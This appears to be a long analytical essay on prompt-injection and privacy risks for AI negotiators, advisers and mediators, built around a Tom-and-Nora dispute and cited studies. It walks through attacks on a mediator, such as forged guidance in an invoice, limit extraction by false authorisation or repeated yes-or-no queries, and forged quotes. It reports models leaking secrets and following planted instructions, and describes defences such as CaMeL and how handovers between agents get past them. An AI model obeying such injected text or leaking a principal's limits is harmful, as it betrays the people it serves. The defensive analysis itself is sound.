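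Current chat software makes it harder for an AI mediator to tell who said what. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that models normally learn from conversations with a single user. When several people share an assistant, developers usually put all their messages under one user tag and add names as ordinary text. If Tom and Nora shared a mediator set up this way, Tom could write Nora's name in his own message, followed by a concession she never made.

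When instructions conflict in an office, an assistant can follow the more senior person, but neither Tom nor Nora outranks the other. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model without a clear rule for such conflicts may favour whoever writes more assertively or more often.

A mediator also has to write to both sides, and either could be an attacker. Mara's assistant could safely mention her limit because only Mara was reading. Even good mediation reveals some private information. For example, if the mediator suggests that Tom accept less in return for payment by Friday, Nora may guess that he is short of cash.

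In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a quarrel with an AI buyer over a basketball jersey. Some had an AI mediator running on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had none. The mediators could see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology. The AI mediator used this information to suggest a trade between these issues at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the human mediators. If a mediator never used what the parties had told it, it would leak less but also find fewer such trades.

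### Steering the proposal

Suppose the mediator would normally propose the midpoint between the two limits, $7,000. In his private session, Tom uploads an invoice that ends with a passage that looks like the platform's guidance on building disputes. According to the passage, a fair proposal starts from the invoice and deducts only documented repairs. If the mediator takes this for the platform's own rule, it might propose $8,500. Nora would accept, because that is still below her limit, and would pay $1,500 more than the midpoint.

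A false summary would be easier to catch than a manipulated proposal. If the mediator wrote in the shared chat that both sides considered the crack cosmetic, Nora would know she had never agreed to this. She can't check a proposal this way, because a dispute has no correct settlement to compare it with. Authors who hid instructions to AI reviewers benefited from a similar uncertainty about the right score.

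Tom could also influence what the mediator passes on rather than the number it proposes. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz survey ways to mediate and note that, in game theory, a mediator can steer people just by choosing what to reveal. If Tom's text got the mediator to tell Nora about the cost of going to court but not about the weaknesses in his case, the mediator could steer her without telling her anything false.

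### Extracting the other side's limit

Tom could instead try to get the mediator to reveal Nora's limit. He might claim that she has agreed to share it, or that he is testing the system for the platform. Yang and colleagues tried similar tactics on an office assistant that guarded confidential information, such as salaries. Some users had a right to the information, and others tried to get it with false authorisations, pressure or role-play. The table shows how five models did by the end of these conversations, a quarter of which involved no such tactics.

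| Model | Conversations with a leak | Legitimate requests not properly served |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 11.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.5% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 54.6% |

The models that leaked the least were also the least helpful. GPT-5.2 never leaked anything but failed more than half of the legitimate requests. A newer open model, GLM-5.3, did well on both, scoring 98.1 out of 100 for privacy and 92.9 for helpfulness. Some newer models still protected privacy less well as conversations got longer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth, and a mediation can easily take ten rounds.

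Yang and colleagues also repeated the conversations with only one user speaking, which is closer to a private session with a mediator. GPT-5.2 leaked nothing when legitimate users took part, but it leaked in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker. Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o-mini also leaked more when alone with the attacker, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less. A private session may therefore make it easier to extract the other side's secret from some models, as long as the secret is still in the context.

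These tests used simulated office workers. An office assistant has an easier job than a mediator because it can refuse to discuss salaries with anyone who isn't on a list. A mediator has to use Nora's limit to decide what to propose to Tom, while hiding the number from him.

Tom can profit from learning the limit even if the mediator keeps proposing exact midpoints. Let t be the lowest price Tom claims he would accept and n the highest that Nora claims she would pay. The mediator proposes

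p = (t + n) / 2

as long as t is no higher than n, and otherwise reports that no deal is possible. Nora honestly gives $9,000.

| What Tom does | Minimum he claims | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| Exaggerates without knowing Nora's limit | $7,000 | $8,000 |
| Exaggerates too much | $9,500 | No deal |
| Learns Nora's limit first | $8,900 | $8,950 |

Each extra dollar Tom claims earns him 50 cents, until he goes past Nora's limit and loses the deal. If he knows her limit, he can avoid that risk, as the table buyer did after learning the seller's floor. The mediator would still be following its rule exactly, so neither Nora nor anyone checking its arithmetic would find a mistake.

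### False facts and staged bias

Tom can also give the mediator false information. Suppose a new worktop would cost $3,000, but he submits a forged quote for $600. The mediator then asks Nora, in her private session, whether she has considered that a replacement costs only $600. She would have asked for proof if Tom had told her this himself, but when the mediator says it, the figure looks like one that a neutral party has checked.

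The mediator could reduce this risk by naming the source of each fact it passes on, so that Nora would know the quote came from Tom. That works only if the mediator knows the real source. Choi and colleagues showed, using fake emails and comments, that models often accept a record forged in someone else's name. Tom could, for example, attribute his quote to the worktop's manufacturer.

Nora, by contrast, benefits from delay because she still has the money. She could insult and provoke the mediator in her private session until it writes that the dispute is her fault, then publish that message as proof of bias and walk out. Unlike the other attacks, this one works only if people notice it. It doesn't have to change any proposal, and a single careless sentence like GPT-4's remark about the packaging may be enough.

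The platform could defend itself by showing how Nora provoked the message. But its record of her session also contains what she said in confidence, including her $9,000 limit. Publishing the record without her consent would give other users a better reason to distrust the platform than she had. If the platform doesn't publish it, Tom can't tell whether the mediator was biased or Nora manipulated it.

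### How far the parties' own judgement protects them

An AI mediator can't pay Tom from Nora's account or sign for her. This protects her, because an attack on the proposal succeeds only if she agrees to it. People do turn down deals in mediation. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, someone walked away in 26 of the 55 disputes with an AI mediator (47%), compared with 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences were not statistically significant.

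But Nora, like Mara with her rent, may accept a manipulated figure such as the $8,500 because it is within her limit. If she instead walks out over a biased proposal, she and Tom may lose a settlement that both would have preferred to a court case.

A mediator also has two parties who can object, and each has a motive to look for signs that it favours the other. No opponent checks an adviser's answers this way. This scrutiny should work well for anything in the shared chat, but it does little for the private sessions, where Tom can't see what the mediator tells Nora and she can't see what he uploads. Complaints are also hard to interpret, since people may call a fair proposal biased because they dislike it.

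A mediator holds both parties' limits, so Nora and Tom each have a reason to attack it, whereas only Tom would have a reason to attack Nora's negotiating agent. The mediator has no reservation price of its own, so no one can bargain it down or make it overpay.

People may tell a mediator more valuable secrets because they believe it is neutral. Nora would never tell Tom's agent that she could pay $9,000, but she tells the mediator because she thinks it can help only if it knows. Bergen and Kraus's AI spent ten minutes asking students about their preferences and boundaries, and they trusted it more afterward. That trust made the interview more useful to an honest mediator, but would have helped someone who could read the mediator's notes just as much.

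Trust also affects how the parties treat a proposal. If Tom asked for $8,500, Nora would treat it as an opening demand and answer with a lower figure. She may accept the same figure from the mediator without a counter-offer if she takes it as an impartial estimate. The walkouts show that Hale and Gratch's participants didn't accept everything, but the AI did influence them. After it intervened, the negative emotion in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1. Hale and Gratch didn't test whether people would trust an unfair proposal more because a mediator made it.

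### Separate sessions and secure computation

Some designs try to make a mediator trustworthy by limiting what it can know or reveal. The simplest gives Nora and Tom separate copies of the model and never passes one party's secrets to the other's copy. Tom can't extract Nora's limit with any prompt, because his copy's context doesn't contain it. Bergen and Kraus's interviewer works this way, and they acknowledge that it can't find trades that depend on the other side's preferences. Some person or program still has to combine the two sides' information, and an attacker can target that person or program instead.

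Separation also fails if the server mixes up its users. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports one such flaw in software for running models. When a feature for saving conversations was on, the server checked that a client had a valid key but not that the client had created the saved conversation. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) mentions a 2023 bug that leaked data between ChatGPT users. It also describes an attack on vLLM, another program for serving models, in which one user's data affected the answers other users got, and two users both got a reply greeting "Alice".

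These are conventional software flaws that engineers can repair, and a builder chasing an unpaid bill is unlikely to exploit them. They matter more if the mediator is used by companies or governments, which may have skilled attackers and much more at stake.

A more ambitious proposal is to run the mediator in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner can't read. The parties first approve the program, and the chip then provides cryptographic proof that it is running exactly that program. Each party sends the mediator its true position, encrypted. The mediator reveals only whether a deal is possible, and deletes everything if the talks fail.

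This would protect Tom and Nora from a dishonest operator who wanted to read their secrets or change the mediator's instructions. It wouldn't stop prompt injection, because Tom's text enters the sealed area as legitimate input. The chip can prove that the approved model is running, but not that the model has read Tom's invoice correctly. Sealing the session could also make an attack harder to investigate, since no one else can see what Tom submitted.

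Limiting the mediator to a yes-or-no answer gives more protection, because even a successful injection can extract very little at a time. But Tom could still learn Nora's limit by asking repeatedly, without any injection. He claims a minimum of $6,000, and if the mediator answers that a deal is possible, he knows that she would pay at least that much. Each answer lets him halve the remaining range. If he starts with a range of width R, then after k answers it has shrunk to

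R / 2ᵏ

With R = $12,000, seven answers narrow Nora's limit to a range of about $94. Keeping her limit secret therefore requires a cap on the number of attempts. If Tom gets only one attempt, and a positive answer commits both sides to the midpoint, he is again exaggerating without knowing her limit.

Secure multi-party computation lets people calculate a result from their secret numbers without showing the numbers to anyone, and it doesn't require trusted hardware. For example, three colleagues could find out the highest salary among them without learning who earns what. Tom and Nora could use it to check whether their limits overlap. The program would only compare two numbers, so there would be no language model to attack with prompt injection.

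Running the whole mediator under encryption would be much harder. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) described this as impractical for language models as of December 2025. Even if it became practical, the encrypted model would still process whatever Tom wrote and could follow any instructions in it.

In the most promising design, a separate language model helps each party turn its position into a few definite terms, which the party checks and approves. A fixed program then compares the two sets of terms. A party that injects instructions into its own model can only misstate its own position, which it could have done anyway.

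This protects Nora's limit, but it doesn't stop Tom from exaggerating or lying about the worktop. It also restricts the mediator to terms programmed in beforehand. If the program compares only prices, it can find $7,000 but can't suggest that Tom replace the worktop in return for payment by Friday.

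## How exposure differs between negotiator, adviser and mediator

Tom could put his forged guidance on building disputes in front of Nora's negotiating agent, her adviser, or the mediator she and Tom share. If all three ran on the same language model, the forgery might work on them about equally often. Nora's losses would then depend on what the AI could do next and who would see what it did.

| | Negotiating agent | Adviser | Mediator |
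|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it? | Its principal, the counterpart, and the authors of pages it looks up | Its principal; the counterpart only through text that the principal passes on or the adviser looks up | Both parties, in the shared chat and in private, and the authors of what they submit |
| Whose secrets does it hold? | One side's | One side's | Both sides' |
| To whom does it speak? | The counterpart and its principal | Its principal | Both parties |
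| What takes effect without a human? | Offers, acceptances and disclosures | Nothing, unless its software can send data out | Disclosures, but no settlement |
| How would someone notice an attack? | The principal reads the conversation or compares many deals | The principal checks the advice against another source | A party spots a false statement in the shared chat; only the platform can see both private sessions |

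The negotiating agent leaves the fullest record, but the record helps only if someone reads it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most attacks had to make the AI do something harmful without any sign of it in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In one example, a marketing email got an assistant to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant's record of its actions would have shown the change to the inbox, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that such records are too long for people to check effectively. A manipulated adviser might leave even less evidence, because it can harm its user without taking any action.

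### Two rules of thumb

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three things that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The untrusted content contains the attacker's instructions, which can make the model collect private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three stops the theft. Willison counts loading an image, or even showing a link for the user to click, as external communication. When researchers reported such flaws in commercial products, he writes, the vendors usually blocked the channel used to send the data out. The model could still follow the attacker's instructions to collect data, but could no longer send it through that channel.

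Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more than theft, because its third property includes changing things as well as communicating. If an agent needs untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the power to change things or communicate in one session, Meta wants a human or another reliable check to approve its actions. The name comes from a 2019 guideline for Chromium browser programmers, which Willison quotes in *Chromium Docs* (2025). The guideline lets programmers combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Willison reports in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta changed its label for any two properties from "safe" to "lower risk" after he objected to part of the rule.

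**A negotiating agent has all three properties by the nature of its job.** It knows the reservation price, reads the counterpart's messages and answers them. Meta describes three ways to bring an email assistant within its rule, and none of them leaves a negotiating agent doing the same job:

- The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders. A negotiating agent has to read the counterpart's.
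- It could work without access to private data. A negotiating agent would then have to bargain without knowing its principal's limit.
- A human could approve each message to an outsider. This would turn the negotiating agent into an adviser that writes drafts.

**An adviser can work with only two.** Mara's assistant knew her limit and read the landlord's lease, but its answers went only to Mara. Meta gives a similar example of a travel assistant that searches the web and knows its user's personal details. A person would have to confirm every booking, and the assistant could open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it had built itself. The second restriction matters because an address can carry data, as one did in EchoLeak.

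Meta also allows an agent to change its permissions during a session. Mara's assistant could research rents on the open web first, then lose its web access before she told it her limit. The landlord's false figures could still mislead it, but it couldn't send her limit anywhere. This protection is easy to lose. Willison warns that people who connect their own tools to an assistant can complete the trifecta by accident, and that no vendor can then stop their data from being sent out.

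**A mediator has all three properties, and each party is both a user and an outsider.** For Nora, Tom's invoice is untrusted input and a message to Tom is external communication. A developer who thought of both parties simply as users might wrongly conclude that the mediator never communicates externally and so meets Meta's rule. The vendors' usual fix isn't available either, because a mediator has to be able to write to Tom.

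A mediator could meet the rule by working only in the shared chat and hearing nothing in confidence, though it would probably find fewer trades. Or a human mediator could approve each message, as in LLMediator's drafting function.

An adviser can satisfy both rules and still give Mara the advice that costs her $5,400 a year. Willison's rule doesn't cover bad advice, and Meta says its own doesn't protect against "lower consequence" results such as misinformation in an answer. Treating misinformation as less serious makes sense for an email assistant, where a wrong summary usually does less harm than a stolen inbox, but an attacker in a negotiation may only want the adviser to give a wrong answer.

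### A rough calculation of the loss

Both rules sort designs into acceptable and unacceptable ones, without estimating how much an attack would cost. For one principal and one attack goal, a simple estimate is

expected loss = s × e × D

where s is the chance that the attack sways the model, e is the chance that the model's output takes effect, and D is the loss if it does. An attacker may have two goals, steering the deal and leaking the principal's limit, so the total is the sum of two such terms.

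Suppose an attack succeeds 5% of the time, a steered deal and a leaked limit each cost $10,000, and people follow 40% of the advice they get. These numbers are invented, but the two percentages aren't far from measured ones. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the chip game, players sent about 39% of all proposals exactly as the adviser had written them.

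A negotiating agent's output always takes effect, so e is 1 for both goals. An adviser's advice takes effect 40% of the time, and a leak has no effect if only the adviser's principal can read its answers. With a mediator, a steered proposal still needs the party's consent, but a leak reaches the other side at once.

| Role | Steering | Leak | Total if people follow 40% | Total if people follow 90% |
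|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating agent | 0.05 × 1 × $10,000 = $500 | 0.05 × 1 × $10,000 = $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Adviser with no outward channel | 0.05 × 0.4 × $10,000 = $200 | 0.05 × 0 × $10,000 = $0 | $200 | $450 |
| Adviser that can send email unapproved | $200 | $500 | $700 | $950 |
| Mediator, for each party | $200 | $500 | $700 | $950 |

The steering and leak columns assume that people follow 40% of the advice. If they follow 90%, steering costs $450 in the last three rows and the leak column stays the same.

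Which percentage is more realistic depends on why someone consults the AI. For someone like Mara, who asks because she doesn't know the local rents, 90% may be more realistic than 40%. The 39% from the chip game includes proposals that players made without asking for help, so it understates how often they followed advice they had asked for. Zhu and colleagues also found that players consulted the adviser about half as often when they answered an offer (29% of the time) as when they made one. An attack on the adviser may therefore do more damage by distorting the principal's offers than by distorting her answers.

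Permission to send email adds $500 to the adviser's expected loss, twice as much as raising the rate at which the principal follows its advice from 40% to 90%. On these numbers, a careless principal whose adviser can't send email is safer than a careful one whose adviser can. The email row assumes that messages can leak information but can't commit the principal to a deal. If the adviser could accept an offer by email, it would in effect be a negotiator, and the expected loss would be $1,000.

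Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* quotes Sewani's view that an attack's impact "scales with AI privilege", and the calculation supports this for agents that can sign deals. But at 90%, the expected loss per party is only $50 lower for a mediator with no access to email or payments than for the negotiating agent.

If Tom attacked, replacing Nora's negotiating agent with a mediator would lower her expected loss from $1,000 to $700, but replacing a closed adviser with a mediator would raise it from $200 to $700. If Nora attacked too, each might recover some of their loss from the other. If only Tom attacked, Nora would bear the whole expected loss, and Tom would gain much of it through a better price.

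### What the calculation leaves out

The formula covers a single attempt. A counterpart who had 20 independent tries, each with a 5% chance of success, would succeed at least once 64% of the time. A negotiating agent or mediator that answers the counterpart also gives him feedback on each try.

It also uses the same success rate for every role and goal. Participants in the competition knew more than most real attackers, since they could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. But unlike a negotiator, participants couldn't adapt a message to the agent's reply within the same conversation.

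Leak rates can also be well above 5% without any injection. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models that each acted for a principal while a counterpart probed for information with flattery, ultimatums and false urgency. Nine mostly followed their principals' legitimate requests, but as a group they revealed something they should have withheld in 12% of conversations, and in 18% on a fresh set of cases. Three others leaked in only 3% and 1%, but failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67% and 82%.

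For a mediator, the relevant rate could be higher still. In the office tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 leaked in 32% of conversations when it was alone with an attacker. At that rate, the leak term alone would be 0.32 × $10,000, or $3,200, and the mediator would be the most dangerous of the three roles unless the others' rates rose too. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the assumption of equal success rates, although the test involved an office assistant guarding salaries rather than a mediator.

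A smaller problem is that adding the two losses counts any overlap twice. If Tom learned Nora's limit and made her pay all of it, she would have nothing more to lose from a steered proposal. Suppose that each attack has an independent 5% chance of success and that either one would cost her the same $10,000. The negotiating agent's expected loss is then (1 − 0.95²) × $10,000, or $975, instead of the $1,000 found by adding. The overlap would matter more at higher success rates.

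The calculation also covers only one principal, so it understates how attractive a popular adviser is as a target. A message to one negotiating agent has an expected cost to its principal of $1,000, while a false rent table on a website could reach everyone whose adviser reads it. If 10,000 people with closed advisers relied on that page for similar deals, their combined expected loss would be $2 million. An attacker with one large deal at stake would prefer to target the negotiating agent, but a landlords' association that wanted to raise rents across a city would gain more by targeting the advisers.

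A mediator can also have many principals. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines attacks on AI systems that write a consensus statement from many people's comments. In its example, five people answer whether Scotland should leave the UK, and one of them adds an instruction telling the AI to argue that leaving would be beneficial. An attacker may want to amplify one view, erase others or divert the statement to an irrelevant topic. If the participants have told the AI nothing in confidence, it has nothing to leak, so all the harm comes from steering the statement and falls on everyone it is supposed to represent.

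### Approval limits steering but not disclosure

Human approval lowers e, the chance that the output takes effect, but only if the human decides before the harm happens. A steered proposal does nothing until Nora accepts it, but a disclosure takes effect as soon as Tom reads it. *InferPriv* (2026), which studies assistants answering ordinary requests with no attacker, counts every such disclosure as a violation because nobody can undo it.

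A mediator normally asks for Nora's approval too late to prevent a leak. She approves or rejects the settlement, but she doesn't see what the mediator told Tom in his private session ten minutes earlier. Tom is the only party who reads that message, and he has no reason to report it.

The platform could require approval for every outgoing message, as Meta recommends for agents with all three properties. This would help with an adviser's drafts. In an example by Li and Shi, a car owner asks an AI to write a listing, and the draft says she is willing to take $12,000. She could delete that sentence before anyone else saw it. But Nora can't approve the mediator's messages to Tom without reading things Tom said in confidence. Only a neutral human could check them, and that person would then know both sides' secrets.

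A human can also approve a leak without recognising it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) counts paraphrasing, confirming or denying a secret as disclosure, as well as making selective edits that reveal it. In another of Li and Shi's examples, an agent tells a buyer that the seller seems "pretty motivated", which gives the buyer reason to hold out for a lower price. Someone checking the message for the seller's minimum would miss the leak because the agent names no price.

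Zhu and colleagues suggest a veto window, in which an agent's move waits in a queue and goes ahead unless the user stops it. This could work well for offers, since the user has time to compare the price with other offers. To stop a harmful disclosure, the user would have to recognise the harmful phrase before the window closed. Meta also acknowledges that users may approve a warning without thinking, so even a design that follows Meta's rule can fail.

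Nora can turn down the $8,500 proposal and every later one, but she can't make Tom forget that she would pay $9,000.

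## Defences and which role each protects

Since nobody can make Tom forget Nora's limit, a defence against leaks has to act before the message goes out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by where they act. Developers can train the model to resist injections, they can filter or mark the text it reads, or they can restrict what the whole system can do regardless of what the model writes. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, takes the last approach. David C lists it among the first major publications on limiting prompt injection through design.

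### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by Willison to divide an assistant's work between two models. One plans the actions and never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that this stops an attacker from adding actions to the plan, but not from changing the information those actions use. CaMeL therefore adds ordinary code that tracks where each piece of information came from.

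Suppose Mara's assistant runs on CaMeL and can make payments. She asks it to read the landlord's lease, suggest a rent to offer, and pay a $500 holding deposit to the landlord's account, which is in her address book.

1. The planning model receives Mara's request and a description of the available tools, but not the lease. It writes a short program that opens the lease, has the reading model extract the rents, looks up the account, pays $500 and shows Mara a suggestion.
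2. The reading model receives the lease and returns the rents. The program stores them as a variable, which the planning model never sees.
3. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It tags every value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the developer's policies and allows or denies the call.

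If the landlord has hidden in the lease an order to send $5,000 to another account, the order may fully compromise the reading model, but that model can't make payments, and the program has no step that pays $5,000.

The tags matter if Mara instead asks the assistant to pay the deposit to whatever account the lease names. The program now contains a payment whose recipient comes from the landlord's text. Nikolaou and colleagues give a policy for this case, which in simplified form is

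send_money ⇒ not (recipient untrusted or amount untrusted)

The interpreter would block the payment even if both models classified the account as genuine. It would also block the payment if the account really was genuine, so the developer would need a way for Mara to approve it.

CaMeL does not stop the five invented rents. The reading model extracts them correctly, the program averages them, and the assistant suggests $2,850. No policy forbids showing Mara a number from a lease she asked the assistant to read. The interpreter records that all five rents came from the landlord's document, and a well-designed assistant could tell her so. But CaMeL cannot check whether the rents are true.

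False information can also affect actions. Suppose the program offers $2,850 if local rents average more than $2,800, and $2,400 otherwise. The invented rents then determine which offer the program sends. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "branch steering" and don't count it as a security failure, because both offers were in the original plan.

### Why bargaining is a hard case for CaMeL

An agent that sells a chair can't plan the whole conversation before it reads the buyer's first message. A program could accept any offer above a set price and counter the rest, but it would need a branch for every question the buyer might ask. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, finds that most can't support tasks like this, where the right next step depends on what the agent has just read.

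A sensible counter-offer depends on the owner's minimum, so it inherits the minimum's tag, which allows only the owner to read it. A strict policy would therefore block every counter-offer. If the developer makes an exception for offers, the buyer can learn something about the minimum from them, as he can when he bargains with a person.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and 35 attack goals. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted it to teams in which one agent gives work to several specialist agents. They ran 949 attacked tasks per model and measured the share in which the attacker succeeded.

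| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

CaMeL made a large difference to two older models but could not improve GPT-5.5's result, because GPT-5.5 had already resisted every attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, since stronger attacks might succeed. Flash Lite's low attack success rate may partly reflect incompetence, because it completed only 28% of the tasks when not under attack.

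The researchers measured the loss of usefulness on a separate set of 112 professional tasks. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any of it. To get reasonable results, the researchers had to add a description of the output format to every tool.

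Small models struggle even more. In a case study from *CapLite* (2026), a CaMeL agent running on Qwen3-1.7B called the model 30 times without using any tools. In another, an attacker tried to redirect a payment by an agent running on Qwen3-8B. The undefended agent sent the attacker the money. The CaMeL agent stopped with an empty answer, which kept the money from the attacker but left the user's task undone.

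All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL in the team test used handovers between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a team of agents that had to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie. Someone had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated the planted text as data. But the agent in charge pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added the email to its program.

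Their repair resembles the parameterised query that fixed SQL injection. One agent sends another a command and puts all outside information in separate variables, which the second agent's planning model can't access. This reduced successful attacks to zero but lowered usefulness by a further 3.2 points. A similar handover could occur in a negotiation if Mara's adviser summarised the landlord's email for another agent that wrote her replies.

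*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a failure with a single agent. A user told a CaMeL agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the instructions required, so whoever had written the file controlled the agent. Turning on the policy checks blocked every attack in these tests but made the agent far less useful. The paper argues that such cases are a limit of this whole family of defences, because the user has asked the agent to obey the document.

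The original CaMeL tests also counted as a successful attack a case in which the assistant only quoted a hotel review containing the attacker's sentence. *The LLMbda Calculus* treats this as a quirk of the scoring, which searched the answer for certain words. That is fair if the purpose is to prevent unauthorised actions, but someone attacking an adviser may only want to plant a sentence in its answer. *CapLite* includes a similar attack on its own defence, in which the injection changed only the final answer.

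### Training models to rank instructions by source

CaMeL is designed on the assumption that the reading model will sometimes be fooled. Developers also try to make models harder to fool by training them to rank the system prompt above the user's requests, and both above text from tools. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, and the model learns to prefer the answer that follows the higher-ranked source.

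According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on direct tests of this ranking and 97.13% on indirect injection. Its failure rate was much higher when the attack came in outside content (2.87%) than in direct tests (0.01%). Mara's assistant faces the harder, indirect kind of attack because it reads a lease.

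OpenAI built a model that invents attacks for use in training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that this attacker was trained through self-play, and that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack many times in different words.

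Ranking also has limits in a negotiation. It works only if the model knows who wrote each passage, and Choi and colleagues' forged records show how often it doesn't. A mediator has two users of equal rank, so ranking can't settle whether it should obey Tom or Nora. Ranking also applies only to instructions, so it doesn't stop a false claim such as an invented rent.

### Filters and human confirmation

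The simplest filters block known phrases, and David C advises caution with these because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways. A second model is a more flexible filter, but Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* warns that a small model may not understand an instruction hidden in a puzzle or role-play that the main model can decode and follow. It adds that a filter as capable as the main model makes every request slower and more expensive.

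Safeguards around the model can still help a great deal. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts at each task. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with its newer ones. Because the older safeguards made so little difference, the presence of a filter is weak evidence that a system is secure.

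Asking the user for confirmation works best when the question is specific. OpenAI's Safe Url, as Blockchain News describes it, looks for attempts to send information from a conversation to a third party. It shows the user what would be sent and blocks it unless the user confirms. This suits an adviser better than a negotiating agent, because an adviser rarely has a reason to send anything to third parties, while a negotiating agent routinely writes to the counterpart.

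A confirmation prompt could also use CaMeL's tags to show the person deciding where the payment details came from. If the prompt reads "Pay $500 to an account number found on page 28 of the lease?" instead of just "Pay $500?", Mara has a reason to call the landlord before she approves it.

### A price floor that the model never sees

The owner of the $200 chair could store her $140 minimum in a small program and keep it out of the model's context. The model has to submit every acceptance to the program, which rejects any price below $140, so if the buyer talks the model into accepting $110, the program refuses. An injection can't change this check, and the model can't reveal a number it has never received. If Inject+Voss sent this agent its form, the agent might still fill it in, but with guesses.

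The program has to refuse without giving the reason. If it returned "below the minimum of $140", that message would enter the context as a tool result, and the buyer could then extract the minimum.

To get more than the minimum, the program could give the model a target that falls during the conversation. With an asking price A, a minimum m and a reduction of c dollars per round, the lowest price the model may accept in round k is

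a(k) = max(m, A − c × k)

If A is $200, m is $140 and c is $10, the target in round two is $180. A buyer who gains complete control of the model then can learn the target and buy the chair for $180, but no less. By round six, the target has fallen to $140, so a patient buyer can still get the lowest price. The owner could stop the reductions at $160, but would then lose any buyer willing to pay only $150.

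The buyer could also test the program with a series of offers. Making every accepted offer binding discourages this, because the buyer must then buy the chair at the first price the program accepts.

Code is good at enforcing a limit that someone can state in advance as a number. It can't recognise a remark saying that the owner seems keen to sell, or a forged email like the one that misled Ana. In a job negotiation with several terms, the developer would also need to decide which combinations of salary, holiday and starting date are acceptable.

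### How robust models were in late 2026

The best models have become much harder to attack successfully in standard tests. The following figures come from tests by Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, and give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the July figures from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report Anthropic published with the model. The later figures are from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as reported by iAfrica in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg in *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

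| Model | Published | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Late 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Late 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Late 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Late 2026 | 94.3% |

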